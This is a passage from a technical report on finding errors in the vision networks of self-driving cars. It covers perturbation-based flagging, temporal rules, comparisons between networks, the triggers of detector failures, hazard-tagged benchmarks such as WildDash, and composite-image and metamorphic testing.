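| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | none |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | none |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.28 | weak detection |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.22 | suspected miss, from neighbouring frames |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | suspected miss, from the perturbed pass |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.69 | none |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | none |

In the unaltered video, the network misses the pedestrian in frames 1, 7 and 8. Comparing the two passes reveals only the miss in frame 8. Neither pass detects her in frame 7, so the software can infer that miss only from her detections in frame 6 and again later.

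The software does not flag frame 1. It has no earlier detection to support extending her track backwards from frame 2, and she might have just stepped out from behind a van.

The suspected misses could also be false alarms. A lamp post might have hidden the woman in frame 7, or the detection in frame 8 might be a false positive that the perturbation created. Someone has to look at the frames to find out.

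A two-frame miss is unlikely to cause an accident, because driving software usually links detections over time and can bridge a short gap. The weak detections are more worrying, because the network detects her in only five of the ten frames in the perturbed pass, and slightly worse light on another day could have the same effect.

### From flagged frames to a retrained network

In the system Doonan and colleagues describe, a control program selects some of the stored footage and starts the two passes. After the comparison, the software saves each suspected weakness in a database, and a filter picks out the ones that interest the engineers, such as those involving pedestrians more than 250 pixels tall. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall reaches that size about 14 metres from the camera, so this filter would select the people closest to the car.

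The filter sends the chosen scenes to human labellers, who mark the objects in them. A scene can be a single video frame or one sweep of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers add the new labels to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the whole process with the new version.

Some versions of this workflow automatically request labels after each flag, so nobody has to work out why the network failed. The Ansys article describes a more hands-on process, in which analysts tag each flagged object with suspected triggering conditions, such as glare or a leafy background, and look for patterns.

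Doonan and colleagues argue that labels from flagged scenes should improve the network more than labels from random scenes, because the network has demonstrably not learned to handle the flagged ones. This is plausible, but the application contains no experiment comparing the two. A fair test would label the same number of frames from each group, retrain a copy of the network on each set, and score both copies on separate footage.

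The application also specifies that if retraining no longer brings meaningful progress, the engineers should change the network itself, for example by adding layers. Doonan and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5%, such as a 0.5% gain in precision with no loss of recall. On a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, half a percentage point of recall is five people, so whether a team keeps labelling or redesigns its network could depend on chance. Measuring precision and recall also requires ground truth, so the workflow can search for errors without labels but still needs them to measure progress.

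The workflow compares successive versions of the network by counting the weaknesses each one shows on the same source footage. The retrained network has learned from some of those frames, so the count could fall because the network has memorised them. Footage from a drive not used in training would give a more reliable comparison.

### Errors that the comparison cannot reveal

If the network misses a man in a wheelchair in every frame of both passes, he appears in neither list, so the software has nothing to compare and raises no flag. The tool can find people whom the network detects some of the time, but it may miss a type of person whom the network has never learned to recognise.

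Fewer flags therefore don't always mean a better network. In the ten-frame example, the network produced five flags, but a worse network that missed the pedestrian in all ten frames of both passes would produce none.

The condition for running SCADE Vision's second pass may widen the gap. According to Ansys's product page, the pass applies when the scene contains detected objects of interest, such as pedestrians or cars. If "scene" means a single frame, the software would skip a frame in which the network found nothing, and so miss a pedestrian whom the network would have detected only after the perturbation.

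The comparison also misses stable false positives. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus might get a confidence of 0.9 in both passes and in every frame, so the comparison would treat it as an excellent detection. If blur made the false detection disappear, the software would flag it as weak, even though the blurred pass gave the correct result. A labeller could recognise the error on sight in either case but would receive only the second.

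Using several kinds of perturbation would help with borderline cases, since a network that still detects a pedestrian when the image is blurred may miss the same pedestrian when haze is added. This approach would still overlook a pedestrian whom the network never detects under any conditions.

### How many flags are real errors

Ansys Advantage claims that SCADE Vision finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual analysis. This is the vendor's own figure, and the article does not identify the network or the footage, or explain how the time was measured. The article, Koopman's summary of his talk and the 2023 application all come from people who built or sold the tool. None of them gives the share of flags that were real errors or cites an independent count.

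Without that share, the speed-up is hard to interpret. Suppose the network misses a visible pedestrian in one of every 1,000 frames. A labeller picking frames at random would check 1,000, on average, to find one miss. If 3% of the flagged frames contain a miss, the labeller would check only about 33 of those, or 30 times fewer. In this invented case, the 30-fold gain would be very useful even though 97% of the flags were false alarms. If the network missed someone in one frame out of 100, the same gain would mean that 30% of the flags were correct.

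The calculation also leaves out errors that produce no flags. To estimate how many there are, a tester would have to label a random sample of the unflagged footage. An independent evaluation would therefore need both the share of flags that are real errors and the share of all errors that are flagged.

### Rules about consecutive frames

A tester can also look for contradictions in the network's output over time, without altering any image. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) proposes writing such checks in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language for stating how detections should behave across space and time. In a related patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023), the software takes as input an identifying number and a set of attributes for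 each detected object in every frame.

A rule of this kind might require that once the network has detected a pedestrian confidently, it doesn't lose her over the next five frames. With pᵢ(t) as the confidence for pedestrian i in frame t, an illustrative version is

if pᵢ(t) ≥ 0.7, then pᵢ(t + k) ≥ 0.5 for k = 1, 2, …, 5

In the ten-frame example, the confidence in frame 4 is 0.81, so the rule applies to frames 5 to 9. Frames 7 and 8 violate it, with confidences of 0.35 and 0.44. The lowest of the five values is 0.15 below the required 0.5, and a tester could use this margin to rank the failures in a long recording.

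The rule finds the same two misses as the earlier comparison and needs only one pass. It ignores the weak detections in frames 2, 3 and 6 because the pedestrian stays above the threshold. Like Hologram, it can't catch a pedestrian the network never detects. It also doesn't flag a photograph on a bus that the network consistently mistakes for a pedestrian.

Such rules depend on accurate tracking to link the detections. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians who cross paths, the rule may report a miss that never happened. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van also breaks the rule, so a practical version needs exceptions for people who leave the picture or pass behind something. A rule that the network must detect a particular child at the kerb still requires someone to identify that child in the footage.

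Someone must also choose the numbers in the rules. Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns them from existing data instead. A user writes short pieces of code that calculate features such as an object's speed or the volume of its box, and Fixy learns which values are common. For instance, a car is likely to be travelling at 30 miles an hour but not at 300. Fixy then ranks the most suspicious objects in new data.

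Fixy can search for errors in the network's predictions or in the human labels. To find missing labels, it looks for plausible objects that the network detected but the labellers did not mark. In one example, it found a motorcycle that the labellers had overlooked. Missing labels matter for every test that relies on ground truth, because an apparent false positive may be a real but unlabelled object.

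The team tested Fixy on driving data from Lyft and the Toyota Research Institute. BigDATAwire's *Stanford Researchers Detail New Method for Error Detection in Perception Data* (2022) reports that Fixy found errors in every validation scene that contained any. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't include the number of false alarms or measure how well Hologram performs. Fixy also needs some labelled data to learn from, so it reduces labelling but doesn't eliminate it.

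### Disagreement between networks

A second network can reveal errors that the first makes consistently. If one network never detects people in wheelchairs and another usually does, their outputs will differ in most frames that show a wheelchair user. *Mining Edge Cases from Fleet Data*, an undated guide from the data annotation company Kognic, recommends comparing several models, or a model and a secondary system, to select footage for people to review.

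The benefit of comparing two networks depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a recording, network A misses 50 of them and network B misses 40, and neither reports anyone who isn't there. If the misses are independent, A also misses 5% of the 40 people B misses, so on average two people are missed by both. The comparison then reveals 48 of A's 50 misses.

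Under the same assumption, a tester can even estimate the number of people whom both networks missed. If A finds nA pedestrians, B finds nB and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

N = nA × nB / m

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Here A finds 950 people, B finds 960 and both find the same 912, so N is 1,000, which is correct.

However, networks trained on similar data are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose A still misses 50 people and B misses 40, but they miss 30 of the same people, perhaps because neither training set contained wheelchairs. Comparing the networks now reveals only 20 of A's misses. The networks find 940 people in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 970, which is also the number found by at least one network. The tester would conclude that almost nobody was missed by both networks, when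 30 people were.

One patent application requires different network architectures to reduce this problem. Its claims, as published on the patent examination website Prosecution Insights, describe a consensus algorithm that combines the outputs of a group of validation networks into a substitute for ground truth. Different architectures may help, but networks that share training images can still make the same mistakes. Consensus can also be wrong. If two networks miss a pedestrian and a third finds her, a simple majority vote would record the correct detection as a false positive.

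Different types of sensor are more independent of each other, because a lidar doesn't depend on the colour of a coat and a radar works in the dark. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* tests a method that estimates each sensor's reliability without labels, using Bayesian inference on the objects that redundant sensors report. An earlier study had tried the method on simulated data. This one used real recordings from an area that five sensors could all observe, and checked the method against ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. Sensors can still fail together, for instance in heavy snow, and some objects are difficult for several of them at once.

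Even a car with several sensors needs cameras to tell apart two adjacent pedestrians, so a second network is still useful. The second network doesn't have to be fast when it runs on recorded footage, so a large model such as SAM 3 could check a smaller network's output after the drive.

### SCADE Vision after 2020 and newer tools

In July 2025, Ansys still had a product page for SCADE Vision that described the same two-pass method. The page doesn't give the number of developers who used the tool, and the main published statement about its performance is still the vendor's 30-fold claim from 2020.

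The European Patent Office's record of the earlier application lists a Japanese patent granted in May 2023. In February 2026, a US examiner rejected the later application's claims on finding weaknesses, relabelling and retraining, according to Prosecution Insights' *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* (2026). The examiner found most of the workflow in a 2017 application on video analysis, and judged the comparison of original and altered data obvious given another application. The decision was not final, and it concerned whether the method was new, not whether it works.

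The two-pass idea also appears in software for robustness testing. The documentation of NRTK, an image perturbation toolkit, has an example called *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*. An object detector first processes an unperturbed image, then the toolkit treats those detections as ground truth and computes average precision for a range of perturbed versions. The score measures consistency, so a detector that reports the same wrong objects before and after the perturbation can score 100, while one that drops a false positive after the perturbation loses points.

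Kognic's guide also recommends a simpler method, uncertainty sampling, which selects frames where the network's confidence falls below a set value. It needs no second pass or second network. Kognic warns that this method mixes valuable cases with sensor noise and unfamiliar images that do not matter for safety. In the ten-frame example, a search for confidences between 0.3 and 0.7 in the unaltered video would select frames 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, the same frames that the two-pass method flagged. The two-pass method is worth the extra computation only when a network is confident about a detection that slight noise can destroy. Developers can find out how often that happens by running both methods on the same footage and labelling what each one selects.

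## Errors in unaltered images and what triggers them

After a tool such as Hologram flags a frame, someone has to look at the unaltered image and work out what went wrong. The published results of such reviews are mostly single pictures. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows four errors directly after introducing Hologram. A network missed a real cyclist, reported an object where there was only a lane marking, and missed two people, one next to a light pole and one in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman showed the cyclist and the lane marking together and asked whether this would pass a "vision test" for bicyclists, so the marking may have been a painted bicycle.

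He described such failures as often context-dependent, meaning that the surroundings affect whether the network finds a person. He did not name the network behind any of the examples or give an error rate. The four examples were selected, so readers cannot tell from them how often such errors occur.

Ansys Advantage describes two more cases. In one, a detector that had repeatedly found pedestrians along a city street missed a construction worker in a neon yellow high-visibility vest. In the other, the detection of a stop sign repeatedly weakened, vanished and returned, which suggests a systematic weakness. The vendor selected these examples too.

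How much a team gains by fixing such errors depends on how many different triggers exist. Koopman's slides illustrate this with a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once in 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing reveals each one about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Koopman tentatively suggests that real roads are more like the second case.

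### Forms of error

The visible form of an error determines how a test counts it. The examples below combine the published cases with some invented ones.

| Form | Example | How the scoring counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | A person beside a light pole gets no mask | One false negative |
| False object | A lane marking gets a mask | One false positive |
| Wrong class | A cyclist's mask has the class "motorcyclist" | A false positive in one class and a false negative in the other |
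| Merged mask | Two adjacent pedestrians share one mask | One false negative, or two and a false positive, depending on the overlap |
| Split mask | A lorry behind a pole gets two masks | One false positive, or two and a false negative, depending on the overlap |
| Flicker | A stop sign disappears and returns | False negatives in some frames, with no record of their order |

A tester who sees only the totals can't tell a merged mask from an ordinary miss, though the two may need different fixes. Flicker is visible only in video.

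In slides from April, Donyanavard (2025) describes tiny, seemingly unrelated image changes that caused missed detections, false objects and degraded masks. His results come from images with deliberately chosen changes, so they don't show how often these errors occur in ordinary footage.

### Probable causes

The published cases suggest several causes. The person in front of the dark vehicle probably had too little contrast with it. If a coat has a brightness of 0.12 and the car behind it 0.10, sensor noise can easily hide the coat's outline.

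The likely cause of the light pole error is *touching objects*. A distant pedestrian may be only 12 pixels wide. In a feature map with one cell for every 16 pixels, the person and the pole can fall into the same cell, and the network then has to separate them using a single list of numbers. *Small size* makes this worse. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels tall in the image at 100 metres, or about two cells.

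*Unusual clothing* may explain the missed construction worker. *Missing context* is a less obvious trigger. Networks learn which things tend to appear together, so they may miss an object that appears without the things usually around it, or detect an object that isn't there because those things are present.

These causes can also combine. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposed distinction between an edge case, in which one property of the scene is extreme, and a corner case, in which several normal properties form a rare combination. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but the difference matters to testers because testing each property separately would not reveal errors caused by the combination. For example, a network might find people in dark coats and people beside poles, yet miss a person in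 a dark coat beside a pole. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights.

### Checking a suspected cause

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that people's explanations of failures are biased, just like their choice of tests. An analyst who looks at a missed pedestrian beside a pole, for example, will naturally blame the pole. Koopman and colleagues argue that a safety case has to address this bias if it relies on human analysis to claim that a fault is fixed.

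The first check is to count successes as well as failures. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pedestrians, the network misses 50, and 20 of those stand beside poles. If 400 pedestrians stand beside poles, the network misses 5% of them and 5% of everyone else, so poles make no difference. If only 100 stand beside poles, it misses 20% of them and 3.3% of the others. A reader can't tell these situations apart from a list of flagged errors, because the list leaves out most of the people the network found.

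The analysis tools in SCADE Vision support such a count. Ansys Advantage describes how an analyst who suspects that leafy backgrounds cause errors can search the unlabelled footage for stop signs in front of trees and check whether the network detects them consistently. Signs in front of trees may also be in shade more often, so even a clear difference would not prove that the background is the cause, and a stronger test would change only the background.

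The network's failure to detect people in high-visibility vests has at least two possible explanations. According to Ansys Advantage, its training data contained no example of such a vest. A speaker at a forum summarised by the US Transportation Research Board, TRB (2023), suggested that because people rarely wear yellow, a network may learn to associate the colour with taxis. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the network should also miss people in neon pink vests, but if the association with taxis is the problem, it should detect them and miss people in ordinary yellow raincoats.

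A tester could measure the effect of the yellow vest by photographing 100 people twice in the same place, once with the vest and once without. Neither source reports such an experiment, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the network misses 18 people only when they wear the vest and three only when they don't. If the vest made no difference, each of these 21 people would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 times in 10,000. The tester could then repeat the comparison with the pink vest and the raincoat.

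*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that clothing that makes pedestrians stand out to drivers may make them invisible to automatic emergency braking. LBC's *Car safety tech has 'blind spot' for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025) says the trials used three cars travelling at 25 miles an hour and a crash test dummy, and that the concern extends to reflective strips. A dummy lets testers change the clothes and repeat the same approach. But the trials tested complete cars, where the outcome depends on the sensors, the software and the braking decision together. They therefore don't show whether a neural network missed the dummy or, if it did, whether the cause was a reflective strip dazzling the camera, an unfamiliar colour or something else.

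### Children and people with darker skin

Detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of eight detectors. On average they missed 46.57% of children and 26.91% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. Most did about equally well on men and women, but all had difficulty detecting women in a set of photographs taken after dark. The detectors included YOLOX and CSP, which are several years old, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

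If a network misses children more often than adults, the cause may be their smaller size or their rarity in the training images. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing children and adults of equal height in pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at about 31 metres. If the network finds both equally often, size explains the gap. If it still misses more children, their proportions, movements or rarity in the training data may matter.

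Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made this kind of check when they found that detection was worse for people with darker skin. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Are Autonomous Vehicles Racist?*, they ruled out differences in lighting and in how often pedestrians were hidden. The dataset contained three times as many light-skinned people, and giving them less weight in training improved detection of dark-skinned people. This improvement is better evidence that the imbalance contributed to the errors than the imbalance alone, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance was the only cause.

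### Removing cars changes the road

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured the effect of missing context most thoroughly, in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. They removed one object at a time from photographs and measured how a network's output changed for everything else. Their main network was UperNet, a semantic segmentation model, and their images came from ADE20K, which contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes with labels for 140 classes.

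To remove a car, they took its true mask, widened it slightly and deleted the pixels inside. A second network then filled the hole with plausible background. They left out objects covering 30% or more of the picture, because such large holes are hard to fill convincingly. UperNet processed the original and the edited image, and the researchers compared the IoU of each remaining class in the two outputs. For an affected class i and a removed class j, they calculated

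AR(i, j) = (images where removing j changes the IoU of i by at least α) / (images containing both i and j)

where α is a fixed threshold. Removing cars affected the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, UperNet reported a sidewalk that wasn't there after the car had gone. The formula counts changes in either direction, so the percentages may include some images where the segmentation improved.

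Some dependence on context is harmless. Removing a plant affected the network's prediction for its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network then classified the pot as a rubbish bin, which an empty pot resembles. Mistaking a road for a sidewalk because a car is gone is more serious. Shetty and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

Two results suggest that UperNet reacted to the missing car and not to flaws in the filled-in patch. First, each class was sensitive to the removal of only a few specific objects, whereas Shetty and colleagues argue that flawed patches should have caused errors whichever object was removed. Second, in a control on their conference poster, *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, they flipped the car's mask and filled in that area instead, which edited the same number of pixels but left the car in place. The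 segmentation did not change. A general reaction to filled-in pixels is therefore unlikely, though the flipped patch may cover a wall or trees, where flaws might matter less than in the road surface.

More accurate networks were no less dependent on cars. Across the poster's five combinations of network parts, mean IoU over all classes ranged from 0.324 to 0.420. Removing cars affected the segmentation of the sidewalk in 18% of cases for the network with the lowest mean IoU and 22% for the one with the highest.

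Image classifiers, which report what a picture contains without locating it, showed a similar weakness. Shetty and colleagues removed objects from photographs one at a time. For about 34% of the objects tested, a classifier gave the object a higher score when it had been removed than when it was still there but another object had been removed. The rate was over 90% for computer mice, although the average precision for that class was 88 out of 100. In one picture, the classifier apparently relied on a kite to report a person who had been removed. A system in a car that made the same error could report a pedestrian who isn't there.

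### Real roads without cars

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. They made the comparison for the original UperNet and for a version that they retrained on images with objects removed. The IoUs were:

| Photographs | Number | Road, original | Road, retrained | Sidewalk, original | Sidewalk, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a car | 258 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
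| Without a car | 149 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For the original network, IoU was 0.18 lower for road and 0.27 lower for sidewalk in photographs without a car than in those with one. These photographs are unaltered, so filled-in patches can't explain the gaps, but the two groups differ in other ways. A scene with cars is more likely to be a city street with kerbs and a wide carriageway, while one without them may be a country lane or a path through a park. Roads and sidewalks may also cover less of the pictures without cars, and a boundary error of a given width lowers IoU more for a small area than for a large one.

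The retrained network helps to separate these explanations because it processed the same photographs. It improved by 0.04 for road and 0.06 for sidewalk on the pictures without cars, but did not improve on those with cars. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.18 to 0.14 for road and from 0.27 to 0.19 for sidewalk. A general gain in quality should have appeared in both groups, so some of the original gap probably came from relying on cars.

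The remaining gap may come from differences between the scenes or from the retrained network's continued dependence on context, since removing an object still affected road in up to 9% of cases and sidewalk in up to 14%. The effect of missing cars on real images therefore lies between the part of the gap that retraining removed and the full gap. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because it is based on only 149 photographs without cars and has no published error margin.

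The study did not test instance segmentation, so it doesn't show whether a network is worse at separating pedestrians when there are no cars nearby. A tester could use the same method to find out, by removing a car and comparing the masks of the people who remain.

### Tagging real images by hazard

Another way to look for triggers is to collect difficult photographs, record what makes each one difficult, and compare the scores. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues did this in *WildDash* (2018) with frames from YouTube dashcam videos. They took the problems relevant to driving from a published list of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure, particles such as rain or fog, and unusual vehicles or clothing. They rated the severity of each hazard in every frame as none, low or high.

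Their benchmark contains 141 ordinary driving images. The tested network was a semantic segmentation model that they had trained on 18,000 varied street images from a dataset called Mapillary Vistas. For each hazard, they calculated its mean IoU over all classes, S, at each severity. The published impact scores follow the formula

impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low)

so an impact of 0.47 means that the score fell by 47%. Five of the ten hazards show how much the results varied:

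| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Visible car bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |

The results for too much and too little light are plausible, with the worst scores at high severity. But the network did better on severely blurred images than on sharp ones. Blur doesn't help a network, so the blurred images must have been easier in some other way. Zendel and colleagues list blur among the high-impact hazards, but their own figures don't support this. For occlusion, the images without the hazard had the lowest score of all, yet the formula still gives a positive impact. Even the result for the bonnet may reflect the camera's position or the type of car.

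These comparisons have the same problem as those between photographs with and without cars, and they use fewer images. Dividing 141 images by severity can leave few in a group. The tags also can't separate causes that occur together. For example, tunnel scenes scored poorly, and Zendel and colleagues point to low light, uniform walls and the rarity of tunnels in the training data.

The choice of training images affected scores more than any single hazard did. A network trained only on Cityscapes scored 63.8 on that dataset but 15.4 on WildDash, about half the 29.8 scored by the network trained on the larger and more varied collection. Most of this weakness would not have shown up in a test on streets similar to those in the training images.

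WildDash also contains 15 images outside a driving system's normal range, such as an aquarium, a white wall and an upside-down street. The network labelled the top of the upside-down street image as a mixture of road and sky. It had evidently learned where road and sky usually appear in a picture, which is another form of dependence on context.

### A larger set and a significance test

The successor, WildDash2, has 5,032 driving scenes from more than 150 countries. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, use it to test panoptic segmentation. The score is panoptic quality (PQ):

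PQ = Σ IoU(p, g) / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

where the sum covers all matched pairs of predicted and true masks. Both misses and poor outlines lower the score.

They used the Mann–Whitney U test to judge whether a difference could be chance. The test ranks the images by score and checks whether those with a hazard tend to rank lower or higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the hazard had no effect. They tested one network trained on Mapillary Vistas and the same network after further training on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash2 images. The test images were separate from the training images.

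| Hazard | Fall in PQ before | p | Fall in PQ after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or altered road surface | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Particles (rain, snow, fog) | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Dirty, wet or reflecting windscreen | 28.7% | 0.0015 | 26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Blur | 22.6% | 0.0028 | 15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | 15.7% | 0.0060 | 6.7% | 0.0595 |
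| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 12.3% | 0.1502 | 6.1% | 0.1115 |

Before the extra training, seven of the ten hazards had a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05 (the six at the top of the table, and occlusion). Testing ten hazards makes a false positive more likely, so a stricter limit of 0.005 is safer, and five hazards are still below it. This is much stronger evidence than the first WildDash provided. The order of the hazards also changed. Overexposure had the largest impact in the first dataset and a modest one here, while the impact of particles went from 0.03 to 30%. The networks, scores and images all differ between the two tests, so neither order is a general ranking of hazards.

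A low p-value shows that the groups of images differ, not that the hazard caused the difference. Snow on the road, for example, often comes with falling snow and a grey sky, which could also explain the difference. After extra training, the loss on covered roads fell by more than half, which suggests that the network had been trained on too few examples of them. The loss from a poor windscreen hardly changed, perhaps because drops of water hide part of the scene, which training cannot restore.

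The averages also don't distinguish serious mistakes, such as missing a person, from ones that matter much less on the road, such as labelling a van as a car. A van labelled as a car earns no credit in PQ, even if its outline is perfect. Zendel and colleagues therefore also scored broad groups such as "vehicle", which raised the result before extra training from 37.6 to 57.7. Part of that increase comes from averaging over different categories, but some of the errors were clearly confusions between similar classes.

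The larger dataset still gives no clear answer for unusual clothing. The tag for it also covers rare types of vehicle, and only about 25 of the 5,032 frames (0.5%) have the tag at high severity. Zendel and colleagues searched for difficult scenes and still found few such cases, so a tester who wants hundreds of pedestrians in unusual clothes will probably have to stage them or create them artificially.

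## Placing objects into real driving images

Pedestrians in unusual clothes are rare even in collections of difficult photographs, but a tester can add one to a photograph of an ordinary street by making a composite image.

### Making a composite image

In *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision*, Abu Alhaija, Mustikovela and colleagues (2017) put rendered cars into 200 street photographs to train an instance segmentation network. Someone testing a network would follow much the same steps.

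The inserted cars came from 28 detailed 3D models, and each car was given a random colour. A 3D model can face in any direction, while a cut-out from a photo has real textures but shows the object from only one side and in the light of its original scene.

The position of the object determines its size. For a level camera at height h above a flat road, with a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road at distance d appears f · h / d pixels below the horizon. An object of height H standing there is f · H / d pixels tall. Dividing one by the other gives

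height in pixels = (H / h) × (pixels from the horizon down to the object's foot)

If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and is 1.5 metres above the road, a woman 1.7 metres tall standing 20 metres away is 170 pixels tall in the image, and her feet are 150 pixels below the horizon. If the tester moves her cut-out up without resizing it until her feet are 75 pixels below the horizon, she appears to be 40 metres away and 3.4 metres tall.

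To find plausible positions for the rendered cars, Abu Alhaija and colleagues converted each photograph into a bird's-eye view, and annotators drew the free lanes on it. The researchers then placed the cars in these lanes, facing along them.

For the lighting, they joined the views of two fisheye cameras into a panorama that records the light arriving from every direction. The renderer used this panorama to calculate shading and reflections. The object also needs a shadow. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow 2.9 metres long. Lu and colleagues produced the shadow by placing a virtual plane at road level under the rendered car.

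Each pixel of the composite should show whichever surface is closer to the camera, so correct occlusion requires knowing the distance to everything in the photograph. Abu Alhaija and colleagues avoided measuring these distances by always drawing the rendered cars on top, so a rendered car 40 metres away can cover a real pedestrian 10 metres away.

At the edge of the object, a pixel usually contains some of the object and some of the background. Blending mixes the two colours:

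C = α F + (1 − α) B

where F is the object's colour, B is the background's, and α is the share of the pixel that the object covers. Abu Alhaija and colleagues also imitated the camera's flaws by adding colour fringes and blur to the cars and adjusting their contrast.

Finally, the tester updates the ground truth. The visible pixels of the new object form a new mask m, and every existing mask g behind it loses the pixels that m covers:

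g′ = g \ m

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and an inserted car hides 600 of them. Her new mask should contain only the 400 visible pixels. If the tester kept the old mask, a network that marked exactly those 400 would get an IoU of 0.4, and the test would wrongly count her as missed.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of models that drive using camera images, gets its target boxes by comparing the two versions of a picture. It draws a tight box around the pixels that changed by more than 40 grey levels within the area where the object's 3D box falls in the image.

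Abu Alhaija and colleagues trained networks on versions of their images that changed or left out some of these steps. Using the wrong panorama, or none, made almost no difference to scores on real photographs. Scores fell when they left out the imitated camera flaws or placed cars at random in space. Random positions on the road surface worked about as well as the hand-drawn lanes. A network may react differently to these flaws when it is tested on them than when it is trained on them, so a tester can't assume that wrong reflections are harmless.

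### A test that needs no labels

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. If a tester adds a parked van on the left of a street, the network should detect one more vehicle and still detect the cyclist on the right. The tester can check this without knowing what else is in the street.

Let I be the original photograph, I′ the composite, D(I) and D(I′) the network's detections in each, and d the detection of the inserted object. The rule is

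D(I′) \ {d} ≅ D(I)

where ≅ means that the tester can pair every detection on one side with a detection on the other, with the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5, and that none is left over. A stricter version also requires that d exists, meaning that the network finds the inserted object.

The test uses the network's output for the original photograph in place of ground truth. As with Hologram, it therefore reports no error if the network misses a pedestrian in both images, but it does report one if a false positive disappears in the altered image.

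Some violations are reasonable responses to the inserted object. If an inserted van hides most of a cyclist, the network may reasonably stop reporting the cyclist, so testers forbid overlap or ignore the objects that the van covers. A new object can also change the correct class of its neighbour. Cityscapes labels a person on a bicycle as a rider, so a bicycle pasted against a standing person might justify a change from "person" to "rider".

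If the rest of the street is unchanged but the model's output for it differs between the two images, at least one output is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which. Whether the rule is broken also depends on the confidence threshold. At 0.5, a drop in confidence in an object from 0.51 to 0.49 breaks the rule, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

### An elephant in the living room

In its best-known experiment, *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at different places in a picture of a living room. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in another. It also misclassified or stopped detecting some objects that the elephant did not touch.

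An elephant is an unusual object to find in a living room, so the researchers also tested familiar combinations of classes by copying objects to new positions within the same photograph. They found similar errors.

To measure how often this happens, they took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. At every position, they paired the detections from before and after pasting and calculated a score from how much the pairs overlapped, with a penalty for unpaired boxes. A position counted as affected if its score fell below a threshold. Across the five thresholds they used, 10.3% to 75.6% of positions were affected.

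Many of those changes were legitimate because the pasted object covered something. When the researchers counted only positions where it covered none of the original detections, the range was 2.4% to 22.4%. Under the strictest threshold, boxes that shift slightly also count as changes, so the lower figure is a better guide to serious errors. But the positions were five pixels apart in only 29 images, so they are not independent samples, and the rate in other photographs could be quite different.

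The researchers' main explanation is that a network mixes an object's features with those of its surroundings. They tested this on a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra, leaving the cat itself unaltered. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box changed nothing. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label became "cat", and when they filled the area outside the box with random values, it became "dog".

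Non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes, may spread the effect further. If the pasted object hides one detection, a box that this detection had suppressed can reappear and suppress another box.

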